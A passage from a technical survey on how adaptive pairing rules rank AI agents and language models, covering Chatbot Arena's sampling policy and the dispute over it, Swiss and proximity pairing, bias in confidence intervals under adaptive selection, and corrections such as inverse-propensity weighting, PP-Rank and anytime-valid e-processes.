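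Newer hardware and faster approximations would shorten the Bayesian methods' computing times, but sorting would still need almost no computation. Sorting also has no settings to tune. Maystre and Grossglauser gave the other adaptive rules the settings that turned out best on each dataset, so the comparison, if anything, understates how well sorting does.

Sorting relies on transitivity, so a single run can miss a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors with rock as the pivot, paper goes above rock and scissors go below it. The algorithm stops after two matches with the order paper, rock, scissors, and never plays the match in which scissors would beat paper. Repeated runs with other pivots play that match, but the final Bradley-Terry fit still cannot represent the cycle.

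### A benchmark with 17 ranking algorithms

Lanctot and colleagues tested a wider range of algorithms on agents that perform many tasks. In each round, the algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent on that task, and reports a new ranking. For algorithms that need wins and losses, the agent with the higher score counts as the winner, although the agents do not play each other. The error measure described at the start combines missing members of the top k with mistakes in their order, and is averaged over all rounds so far.

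The first experiment simulated eight agents on 50 tasks. Each task had its own ranking of the agents, drawn from a Mallows model. In this model, each pair of agents ordered differently from the true ranking multiplies the probability of a task's ranking by φ. On average, 2.7 of the 28 pairs are ordered differently when φ is 0.3, and 6.9 when φ is 0.6. The agents' average scores on a task ranged between 0 and 100, and single scores varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 20.

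The second experiment simulated eight agents on 57 Atari games, using published averages and standard deviations. The agents included a random player, a human expert and several learning programs. No true ranking exists, so Lanctot and colleagues used as the reference the order with the smallest average Kendall-tau distance to the 57 rankings from the individual games.

These are the errors for the top three after 10,000 rounds:

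| Algorithm | Choice of agents | Synthetic, φ = 0.3 | Synthetic, φ = 0.6 | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | uniform | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| BasicUCB | adaptive | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Batch Elo | uniform | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | uniform | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | uniform | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Uniform averaging ranks the agents by their average score over all tasks. BasicUCB picks agents by the upper confidence limit of their average score and ranks them by how often it has picked them. Batch Elo fits Elo ratings to all the wins and losses so far. Soft Condorcet Optimization, shown here in its batch version, adjusts ratings to minimise a smoothed Kendall-tau distance to the results.

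With eight agents and k = 3, one wrong agent in the top three adds 5/7 × 1/3, or 0.238, to a round's error. An algorithm that made this mistake in about 130 of the 10,000 rounds and no mistakes in the rest would average 0.003. An average of 0.242 corresponds to one wrong agent in practically every round, which suggests that the two score-averaging methods settled on a wrong answer for Atari and that more data would not have helped.

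This is probably because averages depend on margins, while the reference ranking depends only on the order within each game. For example, if one agent scores 100 in 20 games and 40 in the other 37, and a second scores 50 in all 57, the first has the higher average (61 against 50) even though the second beats it in 37 games. Lanctot and colleagues also warn against carelessly combining scores across tasks. Soft Condorcet Optimization had an advantage in this comparison because it minimises nearly the same distance that defines the reference ranking.

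On the Atari benchmark, error depended more on how an algorithm combined results than on which agents it compared. Uniform averaging, batch Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization all choose tasks and agents uniformly, but the largest of their three errors is almost 13 times the smallest. Uniform averaging and BasicUCB choose agents differently but have the same error.

That conclusion does not extend to information gain. Twelve of the 17 algorithms choose agents uniformly, and none of the other five uses expected information gain. Four of the five favour agents that are strong in an estimated game, and the fifth is BasicUCB, whose confidence rule is designed to earn rewards. Comparing BasicUCB with uniform averaging does not isolate the effect of how agents are chosen, because the two also report their rankings differently. On the full ranking, uniform averaging had a lower error than BasicUCB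 on the low-variation tasks (0.002 against 0.007) but a much higher error on Atari (0.260 against 0.074).

Adaptive choice of tasks made the ranking worse in one case, batch Nash averaging. This method treats evaluation as a game in which one side picks an agent and the other picks the task on which agents score worst. It therefore gives more weight to those tasks, whose rankings may be far from the true one. The method's error for the top three was 0.124 at φ = 0.3 and 0.285 at φ = 0.6, the highest in both settings.

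### Choosing tasks when they disagree

Proportional representation was the most accurate method when tasks disagreed strongly, with an error of 0.037 compared with 0.046 for BasicUCB, the next best. It treats each task's estimated ranking as a vote and looks for a smaller set of tasks that represents every sizeable group of similar votes. It draws 95% of its tasks from this set and the rest from all tasks. In principle, this uses fewer rounds on tasks with similar rankings while still sampling tasks with less common ones.

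However, the best-performing setting kept all 50 tasks, so the algorithm chose tasks uniformly. Lanctot and colleagues suggest the gain may have come from how the algorithm combines results. It averages each agent's scores within a task, ranks the agents on that task and then takes a vote over the 50 rankings. It can therefore compare two agents on a task even if they were never drawn in the same round, and each task gets one vote regardless of how often it was drawn.

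Settings that removed about a quarter of the synthetic tasks still matched or beat the best simple baseline in the long run. On Atari, removing tasks increased the error, from 0.045 with all 57 games to 0.075 with about 44 and 0.123 with about 25. Batch Elo had a lower error than all three, at 0.033. The benchmark therefore gives little support for choosing tasks this way, and Lanctot and colleagues call for tests of other adaptive strategies, including uncertainty sampling.

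### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of selection rules changes only which agents are matched and keeps the estimator the same, because a better estimator can also improve the results. Sargent and colleagues kept the adaptive rule the same but supplemented the simulated human votes with predictions from a language-model judge, which raised the success rate in finding the best model from 52% to 74%. Uniform sampling on human votes alone succeeded 38% of the time, so the complete system's advantage over it was 36 percentage points, of which adaptive choice contributed 14.

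*PARWiS* (Bhandari, 2026) reports a much larger gap, which is hard to interpret for this reason. The task was to find the best of 20 items using 40 to 80 comparisons. Its method, which picks the pairs that would change the ranking most, succeeded in 47% of runs when the best item beat the second-best about 81% of the time, and in 17% when it did so about 53% of the time. Random pairing succeeded in 0% to 7% of runs, and the item it reported had an average true rank of about 10.

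Picking an item blindly would succeed 5% of the time and give an average rank of 10.5. Eighty random comparisons give each item eight matches on average. That should be enough to beat blind guessing on the easier data, so the baseline probably did not use the same estimator. PARWiS's success rates were identical at 40, 60 and 80 comparisons, so the comparisons after the 40th did not improve them.

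Mikhailiuk and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the final scores the same way for every rule, and they checked that a maximum-likelihood fit gave consistent results. The shared estimator must also work for both adaptive and uniform schedules. Average win rate does not, because an adaptive rule matches strong agents mostly with other strong agents, which lowers their averages.

Evaluators should also choose a rule's settings without knowing the true result. Rashid and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used the true result to pick settings, and Lanctot and colleagues tried eight group sizes for proportional representation on the synthetic tasks and made the best one the default. Balkır and colleagues came closer to real use by estimating the difficulty of the questions from 17 models and then ranking four other models not used in those estimates.

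That preparation requires all 17 models to answer every question first. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the adaptive method makes up for this extra work only after about 70 further model evaluations. Their headline figure, that the method uses 2% of the questions, does not count the preparation.

The comparison should also include the time spent choosing matches. If each choice takes 0.3 seconds and each match takes one second, an information-gain rule has to save 23% of the matches to finish at the same time as random pairing. With 1,000 agents, each choice takes 40 seconds, so the rule would have to save 98% of the matches if each lasted one second, but under 2% if each lasted 40 minutes. The time αIG spends on its 80,000 computations of α-Rank per choice should be counted in the same way.

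Waiting for results can take longer than computing which match to run next, unless the evaluator selects matches in batches, as Li and colleagues do. On 100 machines, an adaptive rule that halves the number of matches but requires running them one at a time would take 50 times as long as uniform sampling, which can run 100 matches at once.

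## How public model leaderboards choose pairings

Public leaderboards get their votes from people who came to use the models, so they can't choose pairings for ranking accuracy alone. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, the site chooses two models to answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

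### The Chatbot Arena rule

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report that the site collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models between April 2023 and January 2024. It gave extra votes to pairings of models with similar performance. They then developed a rule that draws each pairing with a probability proportional to

√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n+1)),

where n is the number of votes on the pairing so far and σ² is an estimated variance. The first term is the current standard error of the pairing's win rate, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. The rule therefore favours pairings whose confidence interval should shrink the most.

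If σ² is the variance of a single vote, which is p(1−p) for a win rate of p, the formula is close to σ/(2n^1.5) for a pairing with n votes. A pairing with four times as many votes as another with the same win rate is therefore an eighth as likely to be chosen. With equal vote counts, a 90–10 pairing is 60% as likely to be chosen as an even one. But each vote lowers a pairing's chance of getting the next one, so in the long run the 90–10 pairing gets about 82% as many votes as the even one.

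The rule produces a schedule close to a round robin, as does maximising information gain about the payoffs. It approximates the information gain about each pairing's win rate separately. It does not account for what votes on other pairings imply about the same two models, or for whether the pairing could still change the ranking.

Taken literally, the paper's definition of σ² makes a pairing's chance of being drawn depend on which model is listed first. Chiang and colleagues count a win for the second-listed model as 1 and a win for the first as 0, then divide by the probability of drawing that pairing. With 50 models and initially equal probabilities, a pairing that the second model wins 90% of the time is then three times as likely to be drawn as one that the first model wins 90% of the time, even though the two are equally one-sided.

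Chiang and colleagues tested the rule by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from it. The rule needed 35% fewer votes than random pairing to estimate the win rates to a precision of 0.2 (4,400 against 6,800), but only 5% fewer to estimate the ratings to a precision of 0.3 (16,400 against 17,200). The result for ratings matters more for a leaderboard, which ranks models by their ratings.

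Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, report a rule that needs fewer votes than Arena's 2024 rule to reduce the uncertainty about a chosen model. The rule uses an estimate of how much one more vote would change a measure of that uncertainty, which can be calculated without refitting all the ratings. The measure is 1 divided by the sum of p(1−p) over the model's votes, where p is the model's predicted chance of winning, so it falls most when the model meets opponents of similar strength. It treats the opponents' ratings as exactly known, which is reasonable for one newcomer among established models but not for a new leaderboard.

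### Arena in 2026

Arena's current policy is closer to uniform sampling and does not mention the 2024 rule. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) describes a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform" but allows adjustments, such as showing new and leading models more often. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version that also covers tests of models as agents, keeps the general wording but drops these examples. Under both versions, every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. Up to 80% may include an unreleased model that a developer is testing under an anonymous label. Arena reweights the votes to correct the ratings for unequal sampling.

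*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the weights also change as models join and leave the site. Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes have counted towards the ratings since May 12. They come with longer and harder prompts than other votes. They also favour models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and Arena adjusts its rating model for this.

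LMArena has said that it shows some models more often because visitors want to use the best models and because new models should get reliable ratings quickly. It lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are precisely known, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 Elo points. In early 2024 the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. At 1,500 a day, one of 50 equally sampled models would need about 17 days to reach 1,000 votes. A new model with five times the weight of the others would need about four days.

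Favouring new models mostly picks the same models as an information-gain rule would, because their ratings are the most uncertain. Favouring the best models can also help if the aim is to rank the top of the table. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the top-ranked model by removing five well-chosen votes, so first place was very close. But a rule meant to please visitors would keep showing a leader even when it was far ahead and its matches added little information. Favouring the best models also leaves fewer votes for the rest of the field.

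### The dispute over sampling rates

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena put proprietary models into more battles than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These shares depend on both how many models each company had on the site and how often each model appeared.

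The dispute began when Singh and colleagues noticed that Aya Expanse, an open-weight model they had submitted, appeared less often than proprietary models, according to a passage of theirs quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024. A month later the site published a policy that committed it to a consistent sampling rate across models. Singh and colleagues continued to see differences after that, though they call these later observations anecdotal.

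LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. It adds that the biggest labs often have several of the best models, and that it still samples models from other providers. Both sides therefore accept that the sampling rates were unequal but disagree about whether the policy was fair.

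A rule based only on ratings could produce the pattern that Singh and colleagues found. Comparing the sampling rates of equally rated, equally new models from different companies would be a better test of bias. Even a neutral rule can disadvantage a good model if an unlucky start keeps it out of the leading group, because it then gets fewer votes to correct its rating. A model with a quarter as many votes as a similar one has a confidence interval about twice as wide.

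Arena also shares conversations from its battles with companies that test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues argue that training on such data can improve a model's results on the site. LMArena objects that their experiment measured the gain on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model instead of human voters.

### Placement matches and proximity sampling

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, collect votes inside two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for everyday tasks. From time to time during a conversation, the app shows answers from two or three models and asks the user to pick the best. By July 2025 they had 501,003 comparisons covering 49 models. They paired the first ten or so models at random, and then used placement matches to give each newcomer a rough position:

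1. Match the newcomer T times against the model in the middle of the ranking.
2. Keep the upper half of the ranking if the newcomer wins more often than it loses, and otherwise the lower half.
3. Repeat with the middle model of the remaining range, until fewer than three models are left or the newcomer's win rate is close to 50%.
4. Calculate a starting rating from the last opponent's rating and the newcomer's win rate against it.

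With 100 ranked models, the search takes about six rounds, or 60 battles if T is 10. If the better model always won and every position were equally likely, each round would give about 1 bit of information about the newcomer's position, the most that a win or loss can give. The search ignores noise and any uncertainty about the existing ratings. A newcomer that beats the middle model 60% of the time has a 17% chance of winning four or fewer of ten battles, which could send the search into the wrong half. Later wins would then move the newcomer back up to just below that middle model, which limits the error.

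After placement, proximity sampling matches only models whose ratings differ by less than a threshold h. It favours models that have rarely met one of their neighbours, then pairs them with the neighbours they have met least. Wang and colleagues justify this by the entropy of the result, which is highest when both models are equally likely to win. This entropy is only the first term of the outcome formula for expected information gain, but leaving out the second does little harm under a Bradley-Terry model, where close matches are also the most informative about ratings. The rule uses the number of past meetings as a rough measure of uncertainty, but it ignores indirect evidence from shared opponents and keeps matching neighbours whose order is already clear.

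Wang and colleagues calculated the total variance of the estimated ratings for 100 models spread over 1,000 Elo points. Proximity sampling reduced this variance by 37% compared with random pairing with 10,000 battles, and by 32% with a million. Random pairing would need about 1.6 times as many battles to match the 10,000-battle result. The reduction would be smaller if the models' ratings were closer together.

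The threshold can also be too small. In simulated tournaments, the best value was around 150 points, a rating gap at which the stronger model wins about 70% of matches. With a smaller threshold, only a long chain of opponents connects the top of the table to the bottom, and errors add up along the chain.

A test on 1.09 million real Chatbot Arena votes showed a smaller benefit. Proximity sampling did worse than the baseline at small thresholds and matched it only at a threshold of about 250 points. It reached an error of 3.07 Elo points with 66% of the comparisons, while the baseline needed 75% to reach 3.00. The baseline, which Wang and colleagues call uniform sampling, replays Arena's votes in their original order, so it includes whatever pairing preferences were built into the site's sampling at the time. They measured error against ratings fitted to the full set of votes, so any method's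 error would approach zero as it used more of them.

Finally, they compared their platform's real votes with the same number of simulated votes from uniform sampling. Of the 15 models that had fewer battles under proximity sampling, 11 still had more stable ratings. This analysis kept only pairings with more than 2,000 votes, so it provides little evidence about the early stages of a leaderboard.

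### Adaptive Swiss pairing

A Swiss tournament, common in chess, has a fixed number of rounds and pairs players whose scores so far are similar. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) uses this format to rank nine language models by the jokes they write, with another language model as the judge. For each round, the scheduler sorts the models by a provisional score. It then works down the list, pairing each unpaired model with one that has a similar score and preferring opponents that model has met least. The final ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results.

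Like proximity sampling, this rule approximates information gain by combining closeness with the number of past meetings. It treats the provisional scores as exact and gives every model about the same number of matches, whether or not its rank is already clear. In these tests, the weakest model kept getting about as many matches as the others, although it was more than 200 Elo points behind the next one.

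Ajayi and Mitra compared two short schedules with a full round robin, on 300 news headlines and on 400 prompts of mixed types. With nine models there are 36 pairs that two rankings can put in opposite order:

| Schedule | Matches per prompt | Pairs ordered differently from the full round robin (headlines / mixed) | Pairs on which two judges disagreed (headlines / mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 36 | – | 2 / 2 |
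| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Two Swiss rounds | 8 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 0 |

The third column uses the rankings from the main judge, Llama 3.3 70B. For three rounds on the headlines, the paper reports a rank correlation that corresponds to two pairs in a different order, but its printed rankings differ in three pairs. All the changes between schedules were in second to seventh place out of nine.

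Ajayi and Mitra emphasise agreement between judges, which does not measure whether a short schedule gives the right order. On the mixed prompts, the two judges agreed on every pair after two rounds, even though the main judge's ranking was furthest from its own full round-robin ranking.

The short schedules also changed the ratings by more than chance would explain. HumorGen-7B, a model trained to write jokes, was rated 1,093 (95% interval 1,079 to 1,109) in the full round robin on headlines, but 950 (898 to 1,008) after two Swiss rounds. This is probably because a model's estimated rating depends on which opponents it meets, as it did in Game Arena.

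The tests did not include random pairing with 12 matches per prompt, so they show how much accuracy drops with fewer matches but not how many matches Swiss pairing saves. A simulation with evenly spaced strengths and results drawn from a Bradley-Terry model has the same limitation. With 100 models, three rounds per prompt used 3% of the matches in a round robin and left about 1.5% of pairs in the wrong order. With 100,000 models, three rounds left about 13% of pairs in the wrong order, and 17 rounds left about 7%.

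### Cost, individual users and robots

Visitors to Arena use the models for free, but someone has to pay for both answers in every battle. Under its policy, Arena may retire a model when several developers offer cheaper models with higher scores. None of the pairing rules above uses prices, although an evaluator could divide each match's expected gain by its cost.

Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, do include cost, but their method looks for one user's favourite model within limits on spending and on the number of comparisons. The user may care about several things, such as price or brevity, without being able to say how much each matters. After every vote, the method updates its estimates of how well each model serves each aim and how much weight the user gives that aim. It then favours models with a high upper confidence bound, averaged over the possible aims.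 A vote on one model also changes the estimates for similar models, so the method need not try them all. Like other bandit rules for finding a winner, it leaves the order of the remaining models uncertain.

Robot trials cost more and usually have no opponents. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar and colleagues (2025) choose which robot policy, or control program, to test on which task by weighing the expected information gain about performance against the cost of the trial. Each trial tests one policy on one task, so ten policies and 20 tasks give 200 possible experiments, compared with 45 pairings among ten agents. Results on one task also help predict results on similar tasks, which the method identifies from written task descriptions.

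The work needed to set up a robot trial depends on the trial before it. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial, and changing the task means rearranging the objects or even switching robots. So it can be better to run several trials of one task in a row, even if a trial of another task would give more information. A leaderboard for language models doesn't involve this extra work, because any two models can answer the next prompt.

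## Confidence intervals and stopping when matches were chosen adaptively

Leaderboards usually publish each rating with a confidence interval. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. The usual formula assumes that the evaluator fixed the match schedule in advance and computes the interval once, after the last match. An evaluator who chooses matches based on earlier results, or stops once the ranking looks clear, breaks that assumption. Separately, when one rating per agent cannot fit the results, the estimates depend on which agents played each other, as they did in the Game Arena simulations.

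### Early results and repeated looks

Suppose an evaluator gives every new agent one match against a fixed opponent, and a second match only if it wins the first. An agent with a true win rate of 50% loses the first match half the time and stays at 0%. A quarter of the time it wins the first and loses the second, and a quarter of the time it wins both. Its recorded win rate averages 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%, which is too low because an agent that loses its first match never gets another chance to raise its record. This bias fades if every agent keeps getting matches, and the convergence theorem of Jayasinghe and colleagues gives conditions under which a Bradley-Terry ranking is right in the long run.

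Checking the results repeatedly causes errors even when the evaluator doesn't choose the opponents. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. They computed standard rank intervals with a 5% error limit, using two statistical tests. With a single planned look, a false statement appeared in under 4% of runs. With 200 looks, at least one false statement appeared in 30% of runs with one test and 51% with the other. When the models differed by 0.4 percentage points, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%. Each look is another chance for an interval to be wrong, and an evaluator who stops when the intervals look decisive tends to stop when one is wrong.

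### Inflated reliability in school assessment

School assessors encountered the effects of adaptive pairing before AI evaluators did. Their adaptive systems match pieces of work of similar estimated quality and report scale separation reliability (SSR), which compares the spread of the estimated ratings with their uncertainty. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate SSR substantially. It can exceed 0.8 even when the judgments are random and so contain no information about quality. At an SSR of 0.8, the variance of the estimated ratings is five times what their uncertainty would explain.

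Adaptive matching probably raises SSR partly because a Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for the strength of opponents. Suppose every judgment is a coin toss and an essay happens to win 12 out of 20. Against average opponents, this puts it about 70 Elo points above the mean. An adaptive system would instead match it with other lucky essays. If those average 70 points above the mean, the same 12 wins put it at about 140. Unlucky essays fall in the same way, so the ratings spread out and SSR rises.

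Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that the usual penalty on extreme ratings does little to prevent this. For an essay with w wins in m comparisons, the penalty adds 0.3 × (1 − 2w/m) wins. Adaptive pairing pushes each essay's win rate towards 50%, where the penalty is zero however extreme the rating has become. An alternative penalty replaces w/m with the essay's average predicted chance of beating each of the others. If that chance is 90%, it subtracts 0.24 wins, even if the essay has won only half its comparisons.

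Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each. Four penalties all greatly reduced the bias under random pairing, but only the alternative did so under Swiss pairing. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates a method's bias by repeating the method on simulated or resampled data. The correction removed most of the bias.

Evidence from real assessments is mixed. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a study in which two teams judged the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. SSR was 0.95, but the teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work, SSR was around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. Adaptive pairing may not explain the whole gap in the essay study, because SSR may also be too high when raters judge by different standards,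 as Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma note in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*.

The company behind the software responded by making its pairing less adaptive. The original system matched pieces about 116 Elo points apart, and the company's researchers recommended a minimum gap of 261 to 434 points, with at least 12 to 15 rounds of judging before relying on SSR. According to Kimbell, Bramley accepted a gap of 261 points with 15 rounds but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth it.

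Judging by Fisher information, little of the benefit seems to remain. A comparison at a rating gap of 116 points provides 90% of the information of one between equals, falling to 60% at 261 points and 28% at 434. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 330 points, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs provide about 50% on average.

### A cycle in which the schedule decides the winner

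The biases described so far can occur even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. If it is wrong, the schedule can determine the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of matches. If each pair plays equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three agents the same rating.

Now suppose that 45% of the matches are A against B, 45% are B against C and only 10% are C against A. The fitted ratings put A 38 Elo points above B and B 38 above C, which implies that A beats C in 61% of matches, when in fact C wins 60%. After 10,000 matches, the ordinary 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from about 63 to 87 points, so the evaluator would confidently report that A is better. B would come first if the two common pairings were B–C and C–A, and C would come first if they were C–A and A–B.

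An adaptive rule can produce such a schedule by itself. If chance puts A first and C last early on, a rule that matches neighbours in the current ranking will mostly schedule A–B and B–C. Those results keep A first and C last, so the rule continues to avoid A–C, the one pairing that contradicts the order.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesian statisticians answer that a posterior needs no adjustment for how the evaluator chose the matches or decided to stop. Given the ratings, the probability of the whole record is a product over the matches t:

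P(record | ratings) = Π P(pairing t | earlier results) × P(result t | pairing t, ratings).

The first factor depends on the selection rule and the earlier results but not on the unknown ratings, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The probability of stopping cancels for the same reason. If A has beaten B in seven of ten matches, the posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned ten matches or planned to stop at A's third loss. The argument requires a complete record, so it fails if the evaluator discarded some matches after seeing the results.

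It also requires a correct model. In the 60% cycle with the uneven schedule, a Bradley-Terry posterior after 10,000 matches puts the probability that A is best above 99.99%. The calculation follows Bayes' rule correctly, but no set of Bradley-Terry ratings can represent a cycle, so the posterior concentrates on the ratings that best fit the matches played.

One solution is to keep a separate belief about each pairing's win rate, as the basic version of αIG does. After 1,000 matches between C and A, C's estimated win rate against A is then about 60%, plus or minus three points, however often the other pairings were played. The evaluator can see the cycle, but loses the indirect evidence from shared opponents and needs more matches.

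### Weighting matches by how likely they were

Another solution keeps one rating per agent but defines it so that it doesn't depend on the match schedule. Sargent and colleagues define the target as the Bradley-Terry ratings that fit best when every pairing counts equally. In the 60% cycle, the target is a three-way tie under any schedule.

Inverse-propensity weighting estimates this target from uneven data. The evaluator records the probability π with which the selection rule drew each match and gives the result a weight of 1/π. The ratings β then have to satisfy, for every agent i,

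Σ (1/π) × [Y − P(i beats j)] = 0,

where the sum runs over i's matches, Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and P(i beats j) is the probability that the ratings imply. In the cycle, each C–A match has a weight of 10 and each of the others 2.2. After 10,000 matches, each pairing has a total weight of about 10,000, and the fit returns to a tie.

The large weights reduce precision. The standard error of the difference between A and C is 7.7 Elo points, compared with 4.9 for 10,000 matches split equally. With the uneven schedule, the evaluator would need about 2.5 times as many matches to get the same precision as the equal split.

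The weights also require every pairing to have some chance of selection. A rule that always plays the match with the highest expected information gain selects that match with probability 1 and all others with probability 0, so it gives no valid weights unless the evaluator adds random choices.

PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues published in November 2026, also uses predictions from language-model judges. These take little money to collect but may be biased. Let f be the judge's predicted chance that i beats j on a given prompt, and let P stand for P(i beats j). The equation for agent i becomes

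average over unrated prompts of Σ λ(f − P) + average over human votes of (1/π) × [(Y − P) − λ(f − P)] = 0.

The first term sums over all of i's opponents, and the second average counts votes on matches without i as zero. The weight λ controls how much the judge counts for each pairing. The judge's two contributions cancel on average, so its bias does not affect the target.

For a single win rate with λ = 1, suppose the judge predicts that A wins 70% of the time over a large set of unrated prompts. On the prompts that people voted on, the judge predicts 72%, but people chose A 62% of the time. The estimate is 70% + (62% − 72%) = 60%. The correction removes the judge's ten-point bias towards A and adjusts for the voted prompts, which happened to favour A by two points.

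Sargent and colleagues estimate λ from the data. It approaches 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so in large samples a bad judge does not make the estimates less precise.

### Why some random sampling must continue

A good judge lets the evaluator play fewer random matches, but some are still needed. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of choosing a pairing shrinks to zero while human votes remain noisy, no well-behaved estimate of that pairing's win rate can improve at the usual rate, where four times as many votes halve the error. The judge can predict how people vote on average for a prompt, but only more votes can average out the remaining noise.

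Suppose the chance of choosing a pairing at vote t is 1/√t. The pairing gets about 200 of the first 10,000 votes and about 2,000 of the first million. This hundredfold increase in total votes reduces the error in the pairing's win rate by a factor of about three, compared with ten under regular sampling. People vote too inconsistently for a judge to predict every vote exactly and so remove the need for human votes.

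### How PP-Rank performed

In their test with ten language models and 10,000 simulated votes, Sargent and colleagues compared intervals under four selection rules, each with 10% random choices. They computed 90% intervals for the rating differences of all 45 pairings. The table gives the share of runs in which the interval contained the true difference, for the pairing where this happened least often:

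| Selection rule | Votes unweighted | Votes weighted by 1/π | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five top-rated models | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Closest ratings favoured | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Top 30% of models favoured | 72% | 88% | 88% |

Unweighted votes worked only with Arena's 2024 rule, which samples almost uniformly. Using the judge's predictions alone gave 0% in every case.

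Under the rule that focused on the top five, each of the other 35 pairings got only about 22 votes, and each of those votes counted about 40 times as much as a vote between two models in the top five. PP-Rank used the judge's predictions to help offset the resulting noise. It reduced the average width of the rating intervals from 59 to 48 Elo points and recovered the exact ranking in 36% of runs, compared with 29% for weighted votes alone.

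The simulated votes came from a reward model, which always picks the same winner from the same two answers. People are less consistent and may differ from a language-model judge more than the reward model does, so the gain on a real leaderboard could be smaller.

A second experiment measured how much money a judge can save. It used four artificial models with prices of $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens and a rule that preferred the two cheapest, so most of the spending went on random matches with the most expensive model. PP-Rank reduced the share of random matches as far as it could while keeping the precision of the weighted votes. The headline saving of up to 53% comes from the test with a perfect judge, which no real evaluator has, where costs fell by 52.6%. The saving fell to 41% when the judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true preference probabilities,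 14% at 0.71 and 2% at 0.32.

Ranks on real leaderboards can be very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29, so the votes had not established that it was better than any of 28 other models. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

PP-Rank's guarantee covers intervals that the evaluator computes at one time chosen in advance. It allows for uneven match schedules, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who recomputes the intervals repeatedly as results arrive.

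### Methods that allow stopping at any time

An anytime-valid method limits the chance of ever making a false statement, however often the evaluator checks the results. Recent versions mostly use an e-process, a measure of evidence that behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game.

Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets a fixed fraction of their wealth on A in every match against B, at even odds. With a fraction of 0.1, a win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If A is no better than B, the expected wealth can't grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who declares A better when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false declaration, even if they check after every match.

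If A actually wins 55% of matches, the wealth typically reaches $20 after about 600 matches. A single planned test with the same error limit would have an even chance of detecting A's advantage after about 270, so being able to check the result at any time roughly doubles the number of matches needed here. With a betting fraction of 0.2, the wealth would not grow in the long run, because the bets are too large for such a small advantage. Khosravi and Huo avoid guessing the right fraction by averaging the wealth of five gamblers who bet different fractions.

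This evidence remains valid when the evaluator chooses matches adaptively. The wealth for A against B changes only when those two play, and the choice of match depends only on past results, so the next bet is still at best fair. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, use e-processes this way for votes between pairs of models. Their method, SERPANT, chooses comparisons in a tournament-like way and can stop early or identify the top k.

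According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT corrects for multiple comparisons by dividing the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs. Ten models form 90 ordered pairs, so the required wealth rises from $20 to $1,800. Because wealth grows exponentially, the 55% pairing needs only 2.5 times as many matches, or about 1,500.

SERPANT also infers rankings by transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C. In the 60% cycle, such tests would eventually establish all three results correctly, and transitivity would then contradict one of them. No single ranking would fit all three results, even though the schedule would not bias the individual tests.

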